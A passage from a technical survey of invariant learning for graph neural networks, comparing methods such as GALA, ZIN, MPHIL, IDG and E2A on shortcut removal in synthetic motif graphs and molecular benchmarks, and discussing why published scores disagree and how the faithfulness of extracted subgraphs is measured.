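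This ambiguity depends on errors in the labels. In Spurious-Motif, the motif always matches the label, while the base fails to match it in 10% of the graphs at b = 0.9. For the base to be the cause, the motif would have to be a shortcut that matches the label in every environment, so its link to the label would never vary. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance* rules this case out by assuming that the causal subgraph fully determines the label. The pooled data of the standard motif benchmarks therefore contain enough information to identify the motif as the smallest part that predicts every label correctly, so methods that fail on these benchmarks are failing to learn it from sufficient data.

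### Two assumptions and a remaining counterexample

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions as the minimum for noisy labels:

- **Variation sufficiency.** For every shortcut part, at least two training environments differ in P(Y | G_s), while P(Y | G_c) is the same in both.
- **Variation consistency.** H(C|Y) ≠ H(S|Y) in every training environment.

The first condition is necessary because a shortcut whose link to the label never changes in training looks just like a causal link, even with environment labels. The second is meant to exclude the example above, but its formula does not, since 0.1 and 0.3 both differ from 0.2. The accompanying explanation is stricter and requires the same part to have the stronger link in every environment. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic for molecules, because the way researchers collect data will rarely change whether a functional group or a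 scaffold has the stronger link.

Even on the stricter reading, the two assumptions do not make the causal piece identifiable from pooled data. Lin and colleagues had published a counterexample a year earlier, and Chen and colleagues write that variation consistency resolves it. Its numbers suggest otherwise:

| | Piece A wrong, by environment | Piece B wrong, by environment | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
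| A is causal, B is the shortcut | 25%, 25% | 20%, 10% | A 25%, B 15% |
| B is causal, A is the shortcut | 20%, 30% | 15%, 15% | A 25%, B 15% |

The shortcut varies between environments in both rows, so variation sufficiency holds. Variation consistency also holds, because the shortcut is stronger in both environments in the first row and the causal piece is stronger in both in the second. The pooled data are identical in the two rows, with both pieces right in 63.75% of the graphs, only A in 11.25%, only B in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. The same construction works for any pooled error rates that are unequal and above zero, because either rate could be the average of two slightly different rates.

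Lin and colleagues ran this counterexample with images. In one dataset the digit is causal, and in the other the colour is. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Environment labels | Digit causal | Colour causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers environments from a biased model and then looks for features that are invariant across them. It matches IRM on the dataset where the biased model has learned the shortcut, but fails on the one where that model has learned the causal feature. Only IRM, which uses the true environment labels, does well on both.

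### Auxiliary information instead of environment labels

Lin and colleagues conclude that the missing information must come from outside the inputs and labels. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone recorded each example. One network sorts the examples into environments based on Z alone, choosing the division that makes the learned features look as unstable as possible. The other learns features that remain stable under that division. ZIN identifies the causal features X_v under two main conditions:

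- For every division ρ(Z), H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). Once we know the causal features, the division says nothing more about the label.
- For every shortcut feature X_s, some division makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed amount. The shortcut's link to the label therefore varies with Z.

Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are also necessary for ZIN. In a simulation where the shortcut's reliability changes halfway through a time series, ZIN received only the time of each example. Its lowest test accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments and 57.3% for ERM. On the face photographs, ZIN received other attributes, such as glasses or blond hair, instead of the gender labels. Its lowest accuracy was 47.6% with one attribute, no better than ERM, and 67.3% with seven.

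The choice of Z matters. When classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN scored 66.1% on Africa with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, after training on other continents. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

Researchers disagree about whether such information is available for graphs. Chen and colleagues consider it expensive, often unavailable and impossible to check against the conditions. Gui and colleagues reply that simple groupings, such as those in the GOOD benchmark, already provide useful environment labels. For molecules, these groupings are often based on scaffold or size. Such labels can be computed from the graph itself, so they add no new measurement, only the researcher's judgement that scaffold or size is the shortcut. The quality of the result depends on that judgement.

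### How GALA works

GALA (Graph invAriant Learning Assistant), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, replaces environment labels with the mistakes of a second model. An "assistant", usually an ordinary GNN trained with ERM, first learns to predict the labels. GALA then divides the training graphs into those that the assistant classifies correctly, G^p, and those that it misclassifies, G^n. It maximises

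I(Ĝ_c; Y), where Ĝ_c must maximise I(Ĝ_c^p; Ĝ_c^n | Y) among subgraphs no larger than s_c.

GALA differs from the first version of CIGA only in that it looks for agreement between graphs of a class that are on opposite sides of the division, rather than between any two graphs of the class. Its contrastive loss pulls together graphs with the same label but different predictions from the assistant model, and pushes apart graphs with different labels but the same prediction.

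For example, take 800 graphs with the rates (0.25, 0.15) and an assistant that always follows the shortcut piece:

| | Causal piece right | Causal piece wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, so shortcut right (680 graphs) | 510 | 170 |
| Assistant wrong, so shortcut wrong (120 graphs) | 90 | 30 |

The causal piece agrees with the label in 75% of the graphs in each row. If we draw two graphs with the same label from the whole set, as CIGA does, their shortcut pieces match 74.5% of the time and their causal pieces 62.5%, so the comparison favors the shortcut. If we instead draw one graph from each row, the causal pieces still match 62.5% of the time, but the shortcut pieces never match.

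The result reverses if the causal subgraph predicts the label better than the shortcut does. The best classifier then follows the causal subgraph whenever the two disagree, so an assistant that has learned the task well makes its mistakes on the graphs where the causal subgraph indicates the wrong label. As a result, causal subgraphs never match across the division, and the agreement term favours the shortcut. Chen and colleagues argue that the assistant learns both correlations in this case and that the causal subgraph remains the solution. However, beyond the two assumptions, their theorem requires that the size s_c be known and that the shortcut parts of G^p and G^n share no information given the label. The second condition is meant to ensure that the assistant's mistakes separate the graphs by shortcut, but the pooled data don't show whether they do.

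### The comparison on two-piece graphs

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on a three-class version whose motifs are a house, a cycle and a crane. The column headings give the strengths of the causal correlation and the shortcut. At a strength of 0.7, the generator picks the piece that matches the class 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, so the piece matches about 80% of the time overall. All methods use a GIN, and the test set has no planted bias.

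| Method | Causal 0.8, shortcut 0.6 | Causal 0.8, shortcut 0.7 | Causal 0.8, shortcut 0.9 | Causal 0.7, shortcut 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| ERM with subgraph selection | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
| IRM, random environments | 78.3% | 75.1% | 50.8% | 41.3% |
| V-REx, random environments | 77.7% | 75.0% | 49.5% | 41.7% |
| EIIL | 77.0% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 39.7% |
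| MoleOOD | 49.9% | 49.9% | 38.5% | 34.8% |
| GIL | 83.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| DisC | 60.5% | 54.3% | 45.1% | 39.4% |
| CIGA, first version | 84.0% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Oracle (upper bound) | 84.7% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 78.4% |

Most methods score above 74% when the causal correlation is stronger, but only GALA stays well above 60% when the shortcut is stronger. In the last column, GALA leads the next best method by 29 points. MoleOOD and GIL, which infer environment labels for graphs, do no better than ERM there. In the later test by Halder and colleagues, GALA's lead over ERM in this setting was smaller, at 22 points.

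Chen and colleagues had no environment labels for IRM and V-REx, so they split the training data at random into two halves. The shortcut is equally strong in both halves, so the methods have no variation to detect and their scores stay close to ERM's. The IRM and V-REx rows are therefore not evidence about those methods.

In the first two columns, ordinary training with subgraph selection already reaches 83.8% and 83.1%, and GALA's assistant adds at most about half a point. GALA's results there are therefore only weak evidence against the argument that it should fail when the causal piece is stronger. GALA also benefited from the validation set, which Chen and colleagues used to choose how strongly to weight the agreement term, which kind of assistant to use, and how often to repeat the graphs in the smaller group. In that set the causal correlation is the same as in training, but the shortcut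 correlation is lower by 0.2, though never below one third. This makes the validation set effectively a second environment, which supplies some of the information that pooled training data lack. The comparison is still reasonably fair because the other methods used the same validation set, though most had fewer settings to choose.

A stricter test would swap the roles of the two pieces, as Lin and colleagues did with digit and colour, and select the settings on data pooled the same way as the training set. The impossibility result implies that GALA would then fail on either the original or the swapped version.

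### Other ways to break the tie

Later work mostly replaces one assumption with another. Yao and colleagues object that methods such as DisC and CIGA rely on strong assumptions about how the shortcut and the label are jointly distributed. Their own method, EQuAD, assumes that the shortcut is the larger part of the graph. This breaks the symmetry, since two parts of different sizes are no longer interchangeable, but EQuAD will misidentify the causal part if it is the larger one.

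Sui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification*, address shortcuts whose link to the label happens to be stable across all training environments, which violates variation sufficiency. Their method, UIL, adds a structural requirement. For each class and environment, it summarises the selected subgraphs in a graphon, a function describing a pattern that could have generated a family of graphs. Training then reduces the distance between the graphons of different environments. The method relies on the assumption that causal parts of one class look alike, as acidic molecules tend to contain a COOH group, while other parts have no such consistent structure. Accidental correlations in small datasets may often lack consistent structure, but a planted shortcut, like the tree attached to most houses, does have it.

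For tasks that label single nodes instead of whole graphs, *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) uses the labels of neighbouring nodes in place of environment labels. It looks for pairs of nodes whose shortcut features differ a lot but whose causal features differ little, and makes their representations more alike. This requires the neighbours' labels to indicate which features are causal and which are shortcuts.

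When environment labels exist, a recent theorem suggests that a few environments may be enough. The original guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues covers linear models and requires more environments as the number of parameters grows, though they often found two sufficient in practice. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments can identify an entire causal diagram, provided that every noise term in the diagram shifts in at least two environments. Two-piece graphs do not meet this condition, because the causal piece's error rate never changes. The paper leaves open what can be identified when only some of the noise terms shift.

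## Results on shared benchmarks and real graphs

Unlike synthetic graphs, molecules and social networks come with no record of which edges form a shortcut. To study shortcuts in these graphs, researchers must either add one themselves or infer one from a classifier's mistakes.

### Looking for shortcuts in real graphs

Gui and colleagues created shortcuts in real molecular data by choosing which molecules went into the training and test sets. In their GOOD-HIV dataset, the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication. In the concept split, a molecule's chance of entering each set depends on both its label and its size (or scaffold). For example, small molecules might be mostly inhibitors in the training set but not in the test set.

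DIR, which combines the causal part of one graph with the backgrounds of others, does well compared with other methods when size is the planted shortcut, but badly when the test molecules simply have unfamiliar sizes. Removing a strong shortcut can therefore help on real molecules, but these results do not show how often unselected data contain one.

In *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study node classification, where every node of one large graph has its own label. They ask whether recurring patterns mislead classifiers on heterophilic graphs, in which neighbours tend to have different labels. An example is a telephone network in which fraudsters mostly call legitimate users.

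Their controlled experiment uses four synthetic graphs made of motifs and bases, in which a node's original label follows from the pattern it belongs to or its position there. They then relabelled nodes step by step, so that more and more edges joined nodes with different labels. The accuracy of a graph convolutional network (GCN) fell sharply:

| Graph | Edges joining different labels, lowest to highest setting | GCN accuracy |
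|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 10%, 25%, 50% | 98.8%, 88.6%, 54.5% |
| Tree-Grid | 6%, 25%, 50% | 99.1%, 93.5%, 53.2% |
| BA-Shapes | 20%, 50%, 75% | 95.7%, 89.0%, 61.4% |
| BA-Community | 26%, 50%, 85% | 84.2%, 71.4%, 50.1% |

An explanation tool highlighted the cycle around a node in Tree-Cycles before and after relabelling. After relabelling, the GCN misclassified the node, assigning it the class of most of its neighbours on the cycle. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cycle had become a shortcut.

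The relabelling is a simpler explanation. All nodes within a motif or base have the same features, so a network can classify them only by their position in the graph. If nodes in similar positions have different labels, no rule based on position can classify them all correctly, so accuracy must fall whether or not the network uses a shortcut. The experiment also has no causal subgraph that would give the right answer after relabelling.

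Their theoretical analysis describes a more specific mechanism. In a simplified linear network, one round of message passing multiplies the part of a node's vector that indicates its class by

G = (1 + W · ((1 + ρ) · h − ρ)) / (d + 1).

Here d is the number of neighbours, W is the total weight of their messages, and h is the share of that weight from neighbours with the node's own label. On average, a neighbour from another class contributes −ρ times the signal of one from the same class.

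Suppose a node has four neighbours, each with weight 1, and ρ is 1. Three of the neighbours belong to a recurring subgraph. If all three share the node's label and the fourth shares it with probability 0.6, h is 0.9 and G is 0.84. If each of the three shares it with probability only 0.2, h is 0.3 and G is −0.12, so message passing moves the node slightly towards the wrong class. A classifier could learn to reverse the sign if G were negative for every node, but this is harder when the sign differs between nodes that otherwise look alike.

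Wang and colleagues also propose a method, CD-GNN, which applies DisC's losses and vector swapping to each node's neighbourhood and adds a penalty on statistical dependence between the causal and shortcut vectors. CD-GNN beat all ten baselines on six of seven real graphs. Its lead was largest on Squirrel, where it scored 59.0% and the next best method scored 50.2%. On Cornell, which has only 183 nodes, it was six points behind the best baseline. On the Questions graph it scored 97.20%, but five baselines scored exactly 97.18% in every run, presumably by assigning every node to the larger class.

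These gains suggest that the separation is useful, but they do not identify a shortcut in any of the seven graphs. Identifying one would require changing the suspected pattern while keeping the label fixed.

Zhang and Dai (2026), in *SCL-GNN*, argue that spurious correlations can harm node classifiers even without a distribution shift. In their hypothetical network of researchers, being a student correlates with working on AI. A classifier that uses this correlation may miss an AI researcher in industry, even though the proportions of students and industry researchers are the same in the training and test data. Average accuracy can hide these errors because they affect an unusual group.

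### What DrugOOD and GOOD-HIV test

Most published comparisons on molecules use covariate splits, which put unfamiliar kinds of molecules in the test set. For GOOD-HIV, Gui and colleagues sort the molecules by size or by scaffold (the ring systems and connecting chains left after removing the side groups). They then cut the sorted list into training, validation and test sets, so that no two sets share a scaffold or size range.

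DrugOOD is a benchmark for predicting how strongly drug candidates act on their targets. Its data come from ChEMBL, a large database of laboratory assays. The names of its datasets combine a measure of strength with the property that separates training from test data:

- EC50 is the concentration that produces half of the maximum effect, IC50 is the concentration that inhibits a process by half, and Ki measures how tightly an inhibitor binds.
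- The split is by assay (the experiment that produced the measurement), by scaffold or by size.

Scores on both benchmarks are ROC-AUC values, which measure how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. Random guessing gives 50%, so the scores are not directly comparable with accuracy on a task with three or ten classes.

Gui and colleagues note that DrugOOD considers only covariate shifts. Some scaffolds will still correlate with activity in the training data, and a network may rely on them. But a test molecule with a new scaffold may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as having its active group in a chemical setting absent from the training data.

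Chen and colleagues tested GALA, which uses a second model's mistakes in place of environment labels, on six DrugOOD datasets. Their table also includes an "oracle", a network not subject to the distribution shift. The last column below gives GALA's improvement over ordinary training (ERM) as a share of the gap between ERM and the oracle.

| Dataset | ERM | GALA | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
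| EC50, assay | 76.4% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 14% |
| EC50, scaffold | 64.6% | 66.3% | 82.7% | 10% |
| EC50, size | 61.6% | 64.3% | 84.5% | 12% |
| Ki, assay | 74.6% | 77.9% | 91.1% | 20% |
| Ki, scaffold | 69.4% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 20% |
| Ki, size | 76.6% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 5% |

GALA scores highest among the trained methods on all six datasets, which is unlikely to be chance. But its average gain over ERM is only 2.2 points, and on two of the datasets the gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

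The other methods have no consistent advantage. When Chen and colleagues averaged each method's rank over these six datasets and two others, ERM came sixth of 14. DisC came last, and its scores of 54.1% on EC50 with unfamiliar scaffolds and 50.8% on Ki with unfamiliar sizes were close to chance.

On two-class coloured digits, where guessing would score 50%, DisC scored 50.3% and ERM, which had learned a misleading colour, scored 21.6%. Chen and colleagues cite this gap when they suggest that DisC may work only for shifts in node features, but it does not show that DisC recognised the digits.

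### The same methods in a later comparison

*Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (Shen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, MPHIL, with 16 earlier ones on the GOOD and DrugOOD benchmarks. The selected results below are accuracy for the first two datasets and ROC-AUC for the others. The motif graphs have bases not seen in training, and the digit graphs have new colours.

| Method | GOOD-Motif, bases | Digits, colours | GOOD-HIV, scaffold | GOOD-HIV, size | EC50, scaffold |
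|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.9% | 26.6% | 69.6% | 59.2% | 65.0% |
| DIR | 64.4% | 22.5% | 68.4% | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| DisC | 65.1% | 23.5% | 58.9% | 49.3% | 60.6% |
| GREA | 59.9% | 22.1% | 72.0% | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| CIGA | 67.8% | 25.1% | 69.4% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| GALA | 73.0% | 40.6% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| EQuAD | 75.5% | 40.3% | 71.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| MPHIL | 76.2% | 41.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 68.9% |

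On GOOD-HIV with unfamiliar scaffolds, seven of the 15 earlier methods scored below ERM. Twelve were within 2.4 points of ERM, which is the standard deviation of ERM's own score. GALA and EQuAD, published in 2023 and 2024, do better than DIR, DisC and CIGA on most of these datasets, but they lead ERM by less than two points on scaffolds.

DisC again does much worse than ERM on molecules. It needs a strong shortcut to work, so its low scores may mean that the shortcuts in these data are weak, but unsuitable settings could also explain them.

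### Methods of 2025 and 2026

MPHIL weights the entries of node vectors instead of extracting an explicit causal subgraph. One GNN computes the vectors, and another assigns each entry a weight between 0 and 1. MPHIL then pools the weighted vectors and rescales the result to length 1. Each class has several prototypes, which are reference vectors also of length 1, and MPHIL predicts the class with the best-matching prototype. Training pulls graphs towards the prototypes of their own class and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Shen and colleagues argue that this separation matters because molecules of different classes may differ by a single atom or bond.

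With only one prototype per class, MPHIL's score on GOOD-HIV scaffolds drops from 74.7% to 62.1%, seven points below ERM. This may be because molecules inhibit HIV replication in several ways, so active molecules do not all resemble one another. That variety would be a problem for any method that looks for one causal pattern per class.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) introduces IDG, which drops the comparison between environments that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires. The method builds on the observation that ordinary GNNs produce shorter graph vectors for unfamiliar graphs. As the researchers randomly rewired more of a graph's edges, vector length and accuracy both fell. They explain that a trained weight matrix amplifies only a few directions, which match the training data, and that unfamiliar inputs lie mostly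 in other directions.

IDG therefore trains its subgraph selector to produce long vectors. The loss is

L = CE − λ₁ · ln‖H_Z‖ + λ₂ · L_comp,

where CE is the ordinary classification loss, ‖H_Z‖ is the length of the vector for the selected subgraph Z, and L_comp pushes the edge weights towards 0 or 1. With λ₁ = 0.1, doubling the length lowers the loss by 0.07. A separate step trains the predictor on CE alone.

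According to the theory, the causal subgraph varies less between environments than any other subgraph. This cannot be literally true, because a fragment that is identical in every graph does not vary at all, so the classification loss has to exclude such fragments. It is also unclear why vector length should reveal a planted shortcut. If most houses in the training graphs are attached to trees, the network has been trained on trees as much as on houses.

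In the ablation on GOOD-Motif, removing the length term lowers IDG's accuracy only from 77.8% to 76.1%, while ERM scores 53.5%. Adding the term to ERM does not help. Most of IDG's gain on these graphs must therefore come from selecting a subgraph and from alternating between the selector and the predictor. The length term has more effect on the coloured digits, where removing it lowers accuracy by 5.7 points.

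E2A, introduced by Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, does not select a subgraph at all. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for network weights w whose loss stays low when they change slightly:

L_SAM(w) = max L(w + δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Qiu and colleagues apply the same idea to graph vectors instead of weights. They estimate how far a vector can move before the prediction changes by dividing the classifier's margin, its lead for the right class over the next best, by the slope of that margin. This distance shrinks during training, so a test graph that differs only slightly from the training graphs can end up in the wrong class. E2A tries to increase it in four steps:

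1. Train a GNN with ERM.
2. Train a second model, a conditional variational autoencoder, to generate vectors that resemble the GNN's vectors for a given class.
3. Change the generated vectors step by step so that the classifier becomes less certain about them.
4. Fine-tune the GNN and its classifier to assign these vectors to the right class with more certainty.

The energy E = −ln Σ exp(S_c) measures uncertainty, where S_c is the score for class c. A higher energy means less certainty. For example, scores of 5, 0 and 0 give an energy of −5.0, and three scores of 1 give −2.1.

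These steps don't distinguish a motif from a base. If the GNN's vectors mainly describe the base, the generated vectors do too, and fine-tuning increases the classifier's confidence in the wrong feature. So E2A's good results on covariate splits don't show that it can remove a planted shortcut.

The next table compares these methods with PrunE, which prunes uninformative edges, and LIRS, which learns the shortcut first and then removes it. The PrunE scores and the LIRS motif scores are repeated from earlier.

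| Method | GOOD-Motif, bases | GOOD-Motif, size | GOOD-HIV, scaffold | GOOD-HIV, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRS | 75.5% | 75.0% | 72.8% | 66.6% |
| PrunE | 91.5% | 66.5% | – | – |
| MPHIL | 76.2% | 58.4% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| IDG | 82.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 67.4% |
| E2A | 77.4% | 78.0% | 73.3% | 67.5% |

PrunE's 91.5% on unfamiliar bases is close to the 92.6% that ERM reaches on familiar ones. E2A has the highest score on larger motif graphs. No method is clearly best on molecules. MPHIL has the highest score on unfamiliar scaffolds, but on GOOD-HIV with unfamiliar sizes, LIRS, MPHIL, IDG and E2A are within one point of each other, and the standard deviations of IDG and E2A are 2.3 and 2.6 points.

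### Why published scores disagree

Even the score for ERM on the same dataset varies widely from paper to paper:

| Scores published with | GOOD-Motif, bases | GOOD-Motif, size | GOOD-HIV, scaffold | GOOD-HIV, size | EC50, assay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GOOD benchmark | 68.7% | 51.7% | – | – | – |
| LECI | 60.9% | 56.6% | – | – | – |
| GALA | – | – | – | – | 76.4% |
| MPHIL | 60.9% | 46.6% | 69.6% | 59.2% | 65.3% |
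| IDG and E2A | 63.8% | 53.5% | 69.6% | 59.2% | 67.4% |

The last column matters most for judging performance on real graphs. MPHIL, IDG and E2A score 78.1%, 80.5% and 80.1% on EC50 with unfamiliar assays. All three appear to gain about 13 points over ERM, far more than on any other molecular dataset. However, GALA's own paper reports 77.6% for GALA and 76.4% for ERM. If the papers use the same version of the dataset, most of the 13-point gain comes from a weak ERM baseline.

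Reported scores for other methods also differ between papers. On unfamiliar bases, DIR scores 64.4% in Shen and colleagues' table and 40.0% in IDG's. LECI, which uses environment labels, scores 84.6% in its own paper but 73.2% in the IDG and E2A tables. EQuAD scores 75.5% or 67.1%, depending on the paper.

Agreement between papers can be equally uninformative. The papers on MPHIL and IDG report the same GOOD-HIV scores for ERM, IRM and DIR to two decimal places. These scores probably come from one set of runs that later papers copied, so they do not independently confirm each other. IDG and E2A also share three authors and nearly all their baseline figures.

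Some of the papers' figures are inconsistent. IDG's accuracy on unfamiliar bases is 82.5% in the main comparison but 77.8% in the ablation. The ablation also lists ERM's score on bases as 53.5%, which is its score on size in the main comparison. Three figures in E2A's ablation table (75.41, 76.12 and 49.64) also appear in IDG's ablation table, but for different variants and partly for different datasets. At least one of the tables probably contains copying errors, so neither ablation is strong evidence about which component helps.

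Scores also differ with how researchers choose the final network. Qiu and colleagues found that ERM's test accuracy peaks during training and then declines, while its training accuracy continues to rise. A method's score therefore depends on when training stops, and also on which of GOOD's two validation sets, the familiar or the shifted one, researchers use to choose the network. In a covariate split, the shifted set can help them pick networks that cope with unfamiliar bases without looking at the test set, but the resulting score then relies on more information than one based on training data alone.

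Tuning adds to the problem because Shen and colleagues gave each baseline the best settings from its original paper, and those papers often used other datasets. DisC's settings were chosen for coloured images, so its low scores on molecules may partly result from using those settings unchanged.

Selecting a method's settings by test score can produce an apparent improvement by chance. Suppose a method has ten equally good settings, and researchers average three runs for each. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as ERM's do on GOOD-HIV scaffolds, the averages have a standard deviation of 2.4/√3 = 1.4 points. The best of ten such averages is on average 1.54 × 1.4 = 2.1 points above the true value, and researchers who selected by test score would report this difference as an improvement. For comparison, IDG's lead over ERM on this dataset is 3.7 points. Selecting on a separate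 validation set avoids most of this bias, but only if the validation set's random errors are unrelated to those in the test set.

The underlying networks also differ. Shen and colleagues use a three-layer Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) with 300 values per node for molecules and a four-layer GIN with 128 values per node for other graphs. IDG uses one GIN to select the subgraph and another to classify it, so it has more parameters than a single GIN trained with ERM.

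### Planted shortcuts and molecules compared

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Distribution and Label Consistency for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report results on shared benchmarks and real graphs in one table. Their method, DLG, learns one edge mask to extract the causal subgraph and another to create additional training graphs that still resemble their class.

| Dataset | ERM | CIGA | DLG | DLG's gain over ERM |
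|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Motif, average of four bias levels | 38.8% | 69.9% | 73.3% | 34.5 |
| Two-piece graphs, average of four settings | 61.8% | 67.2% | 79.7% | 17.9 |
| HIV molecules (Molhiv) | 76.2% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 3.6 |
| DrugOOD, EC50 | 67.5% | 68.2% | 69.9% | 2.3 |
| DrugOOD, Ki | 73.5% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 3.0 |

The contrast is large, but the first row exaggerates it. The ERM score of 38.8% equals the average of the four scores that Wu and colleagues published with Spurious-Motif, and their network may have been undertrained. In Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments on similar graphs, ERM scored between 49.6% and 59.5%. Against those scores, DLG would gain about 14 to 24 points, which is still several times its gain on molecules.

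Accuracy and ROC-AUC have different scales, so it is better to compare methods by the share of lost performance they recover. In the next table, the upper limit for GALA is the oracle's score, and the upper limit for E2A is ERM's score on test graphs similar to the training graphs.

| Method and data | ERM | Method | Upper limit | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GALA, two-piece graphs with the stronger shortcut (0.7, 0.9) | 42.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% | 84% |
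| GALA, two-class coloured digits | 21.6% | 68.9% | 67.8% | All |
| GALA, DrugOOD, average of six datasets | 70.5% | 72.8% | 87.4% | 13% |
| E2A, GOOD-Motif, larger graphs | 53.5% | 78.0% | 90.7% | 66% |
| E2A, GOOD-Motif, unfamiliar bases | 63.8% | 77.4% | 92.6% | 47% |
| E2A, GOOD-HIV, unfamiliar scaffolds | 69.6% | 73.3% | 81.5% | 31% |

One explanation is that the shortcuts in molecular data are weak, so little performance is lost to them and a method that removes them can recover only that little. DisC's poor results on molecules fit this explanation, as does DIR's relative success on GOOD-HIV when Gui and colleagues planted a link between size and activity. Neither result directly measures the strength of natural shortcuts.

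Another possibility is that molecules have no separable causal subgraph. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that a small change to a molecule can greatly alter its properties, so cutting out a part or attaching it to a new background may change the label. MPHIL and E2A, which extract no subgraph, do about as well on GOOD-HIV as IDG, which extracts one. This suggests that extraction helps little on this dataset, though a causal subgraph may still exist that IDG fails to find.

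The performance loss may also have little to do with shortcuts. E2A's results on GOOD-Motif support this explanation. The benchmark's covariate splits plant no link between base and motif, yet ERM loses 29 points on unfamiliar bases and 37 on larger graphs. Molecules with new scaffolds also differ from the training molecules in many ways. The oracle may also do better because its training set includes close relatives of the test molecules, an advantage that no shortcut-removal method can restore. In splits by assay, the labels may shift too. If two assays test different proteins, the same molecule can be active in one and inactive in the other, so no part of the molecule alone determines its label.

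All three explanations can be true of the same dataset. Other shifts have the most support, because the covariate splits introduce them by design, whereas no result here isolates a natural shortcut in molecules. A more direct test would compare three splits of one molecular dataset: one with familiar molecules, one with unfamiliar scaffolds, and one with familiar scaffolds whose link to the label changes. GOOD-HIV already contains all three, but the recent comparisons of MPHIL, IDG and E2A report only one score per scaffold or size shift.

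## Whether models rely on the subgraphs they extract

Many of the methods described so far extract a subgraph and then classify it, but accuracy alone does not establish that the subgraph is the reason for the prediction. The network may extract the wrong subgraph, or extract the right one and still use the background. Researchers call an extracted subgraph plausible if it matches the true causal subgraph, and faithful if the prediction depends on it and nothing else in the graph.

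### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness

Measuring plausibility requires knowing the true motif. Two such measures are Precision@5, on which DIR scores 0.19 at b = 0.9, and the AUC of an edge ranking. To measure faithfulness, researchers only need to change the graph and run the network again.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, combine two tests. An explanation, meaning the extracted subgraph, is sufficient if changes to the rest of the graph leave the prediction as it was. It is necessary if changes to the explanation itself alter the prediction. The scores are

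Suf = exp(−average change in the prediction when the rest of the graph changes)

Nec = 1 − exp(−average change in the prediction when the explanation changes).

Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero if either is zero.

A network can be perfectly plausible and still fail this test. Suppose that in the training data, 90% of houses have a tree as their base, 90% of cycles a ladder and 90% of cranes a wheel. The network selects exactly the motif's edges, but gives them a weight of 1 if the base is a tree, 0.9 if it is a ladder and 0.8 if it is a wheel. Its classifier uses only this weight, and predicts "house" for 1, "cycle" for 0.9 and "crane" for 0.8. Every motif edge ranks above every base edge, so the AUC is 100%, but the prediction depends only on the base. If a changed label counts as 1 and we swap in random bases, the label changes in two thirds of cases, so Suf is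 exp(−2/3) = 0.51. Deleting some of the motif's edges doesn't change the prediction, because the remaining edges keep their weight, so Nec is 0 and faithfulness is also 0. The network classifies 90% of the training graphs correctly, and a third of the graphs in an unbiased test set.

The results of necessity tests depend heavily on how researchers change the graph. Some tests delete each edge of the explanation independently, for example with probability 0.3. If all six edges of a house motif matter, such a test deletes at least one of them 88% of the time, even if the explanation also contains 24 irrelevant edges from the base graph. A test that deletes exactly two edges always removes part of the house when the explanation contains nothing else, but does so only 37% of the time when the 24 irrelevant edges are included. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top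 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score on the independent-deletion test rose only from 18 to 21, while the score on their fixed-budget test fell from 54 to 34.

They also prove that for an ordinary GNN that gives different graphs different vectors, the only perfectly faithful explanation is the whole graph. A smaller explanation can be perfectly faithful only if the architecture prevents the rest of the graph from affecting the prediction.

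### Where the background leaks in

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023), an early test of such architectures, found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues say it showed that the classifiers in popular designs seem more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations, and they trace this to four features of the architecture.

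The classifier may receive node vectors that the network computed before masking. As with GREA, these vectors already contain messages from the base. Giving the classifier the original node features instead fixes this.

Soft masks also let information from the base through, because they give every edge some weight. With GSAT's default of 0.7 on Spurious-Motif, for example, messages from the base still arrive at about 70% of their strength. Hard scores would set these weights to zero, but the base's nodes would still enter the pooled vector unless the network also weighted each node by its relevance. Finally, some networks add a virtual node connected to all the others, which carries information from the base to the motif in two steps.

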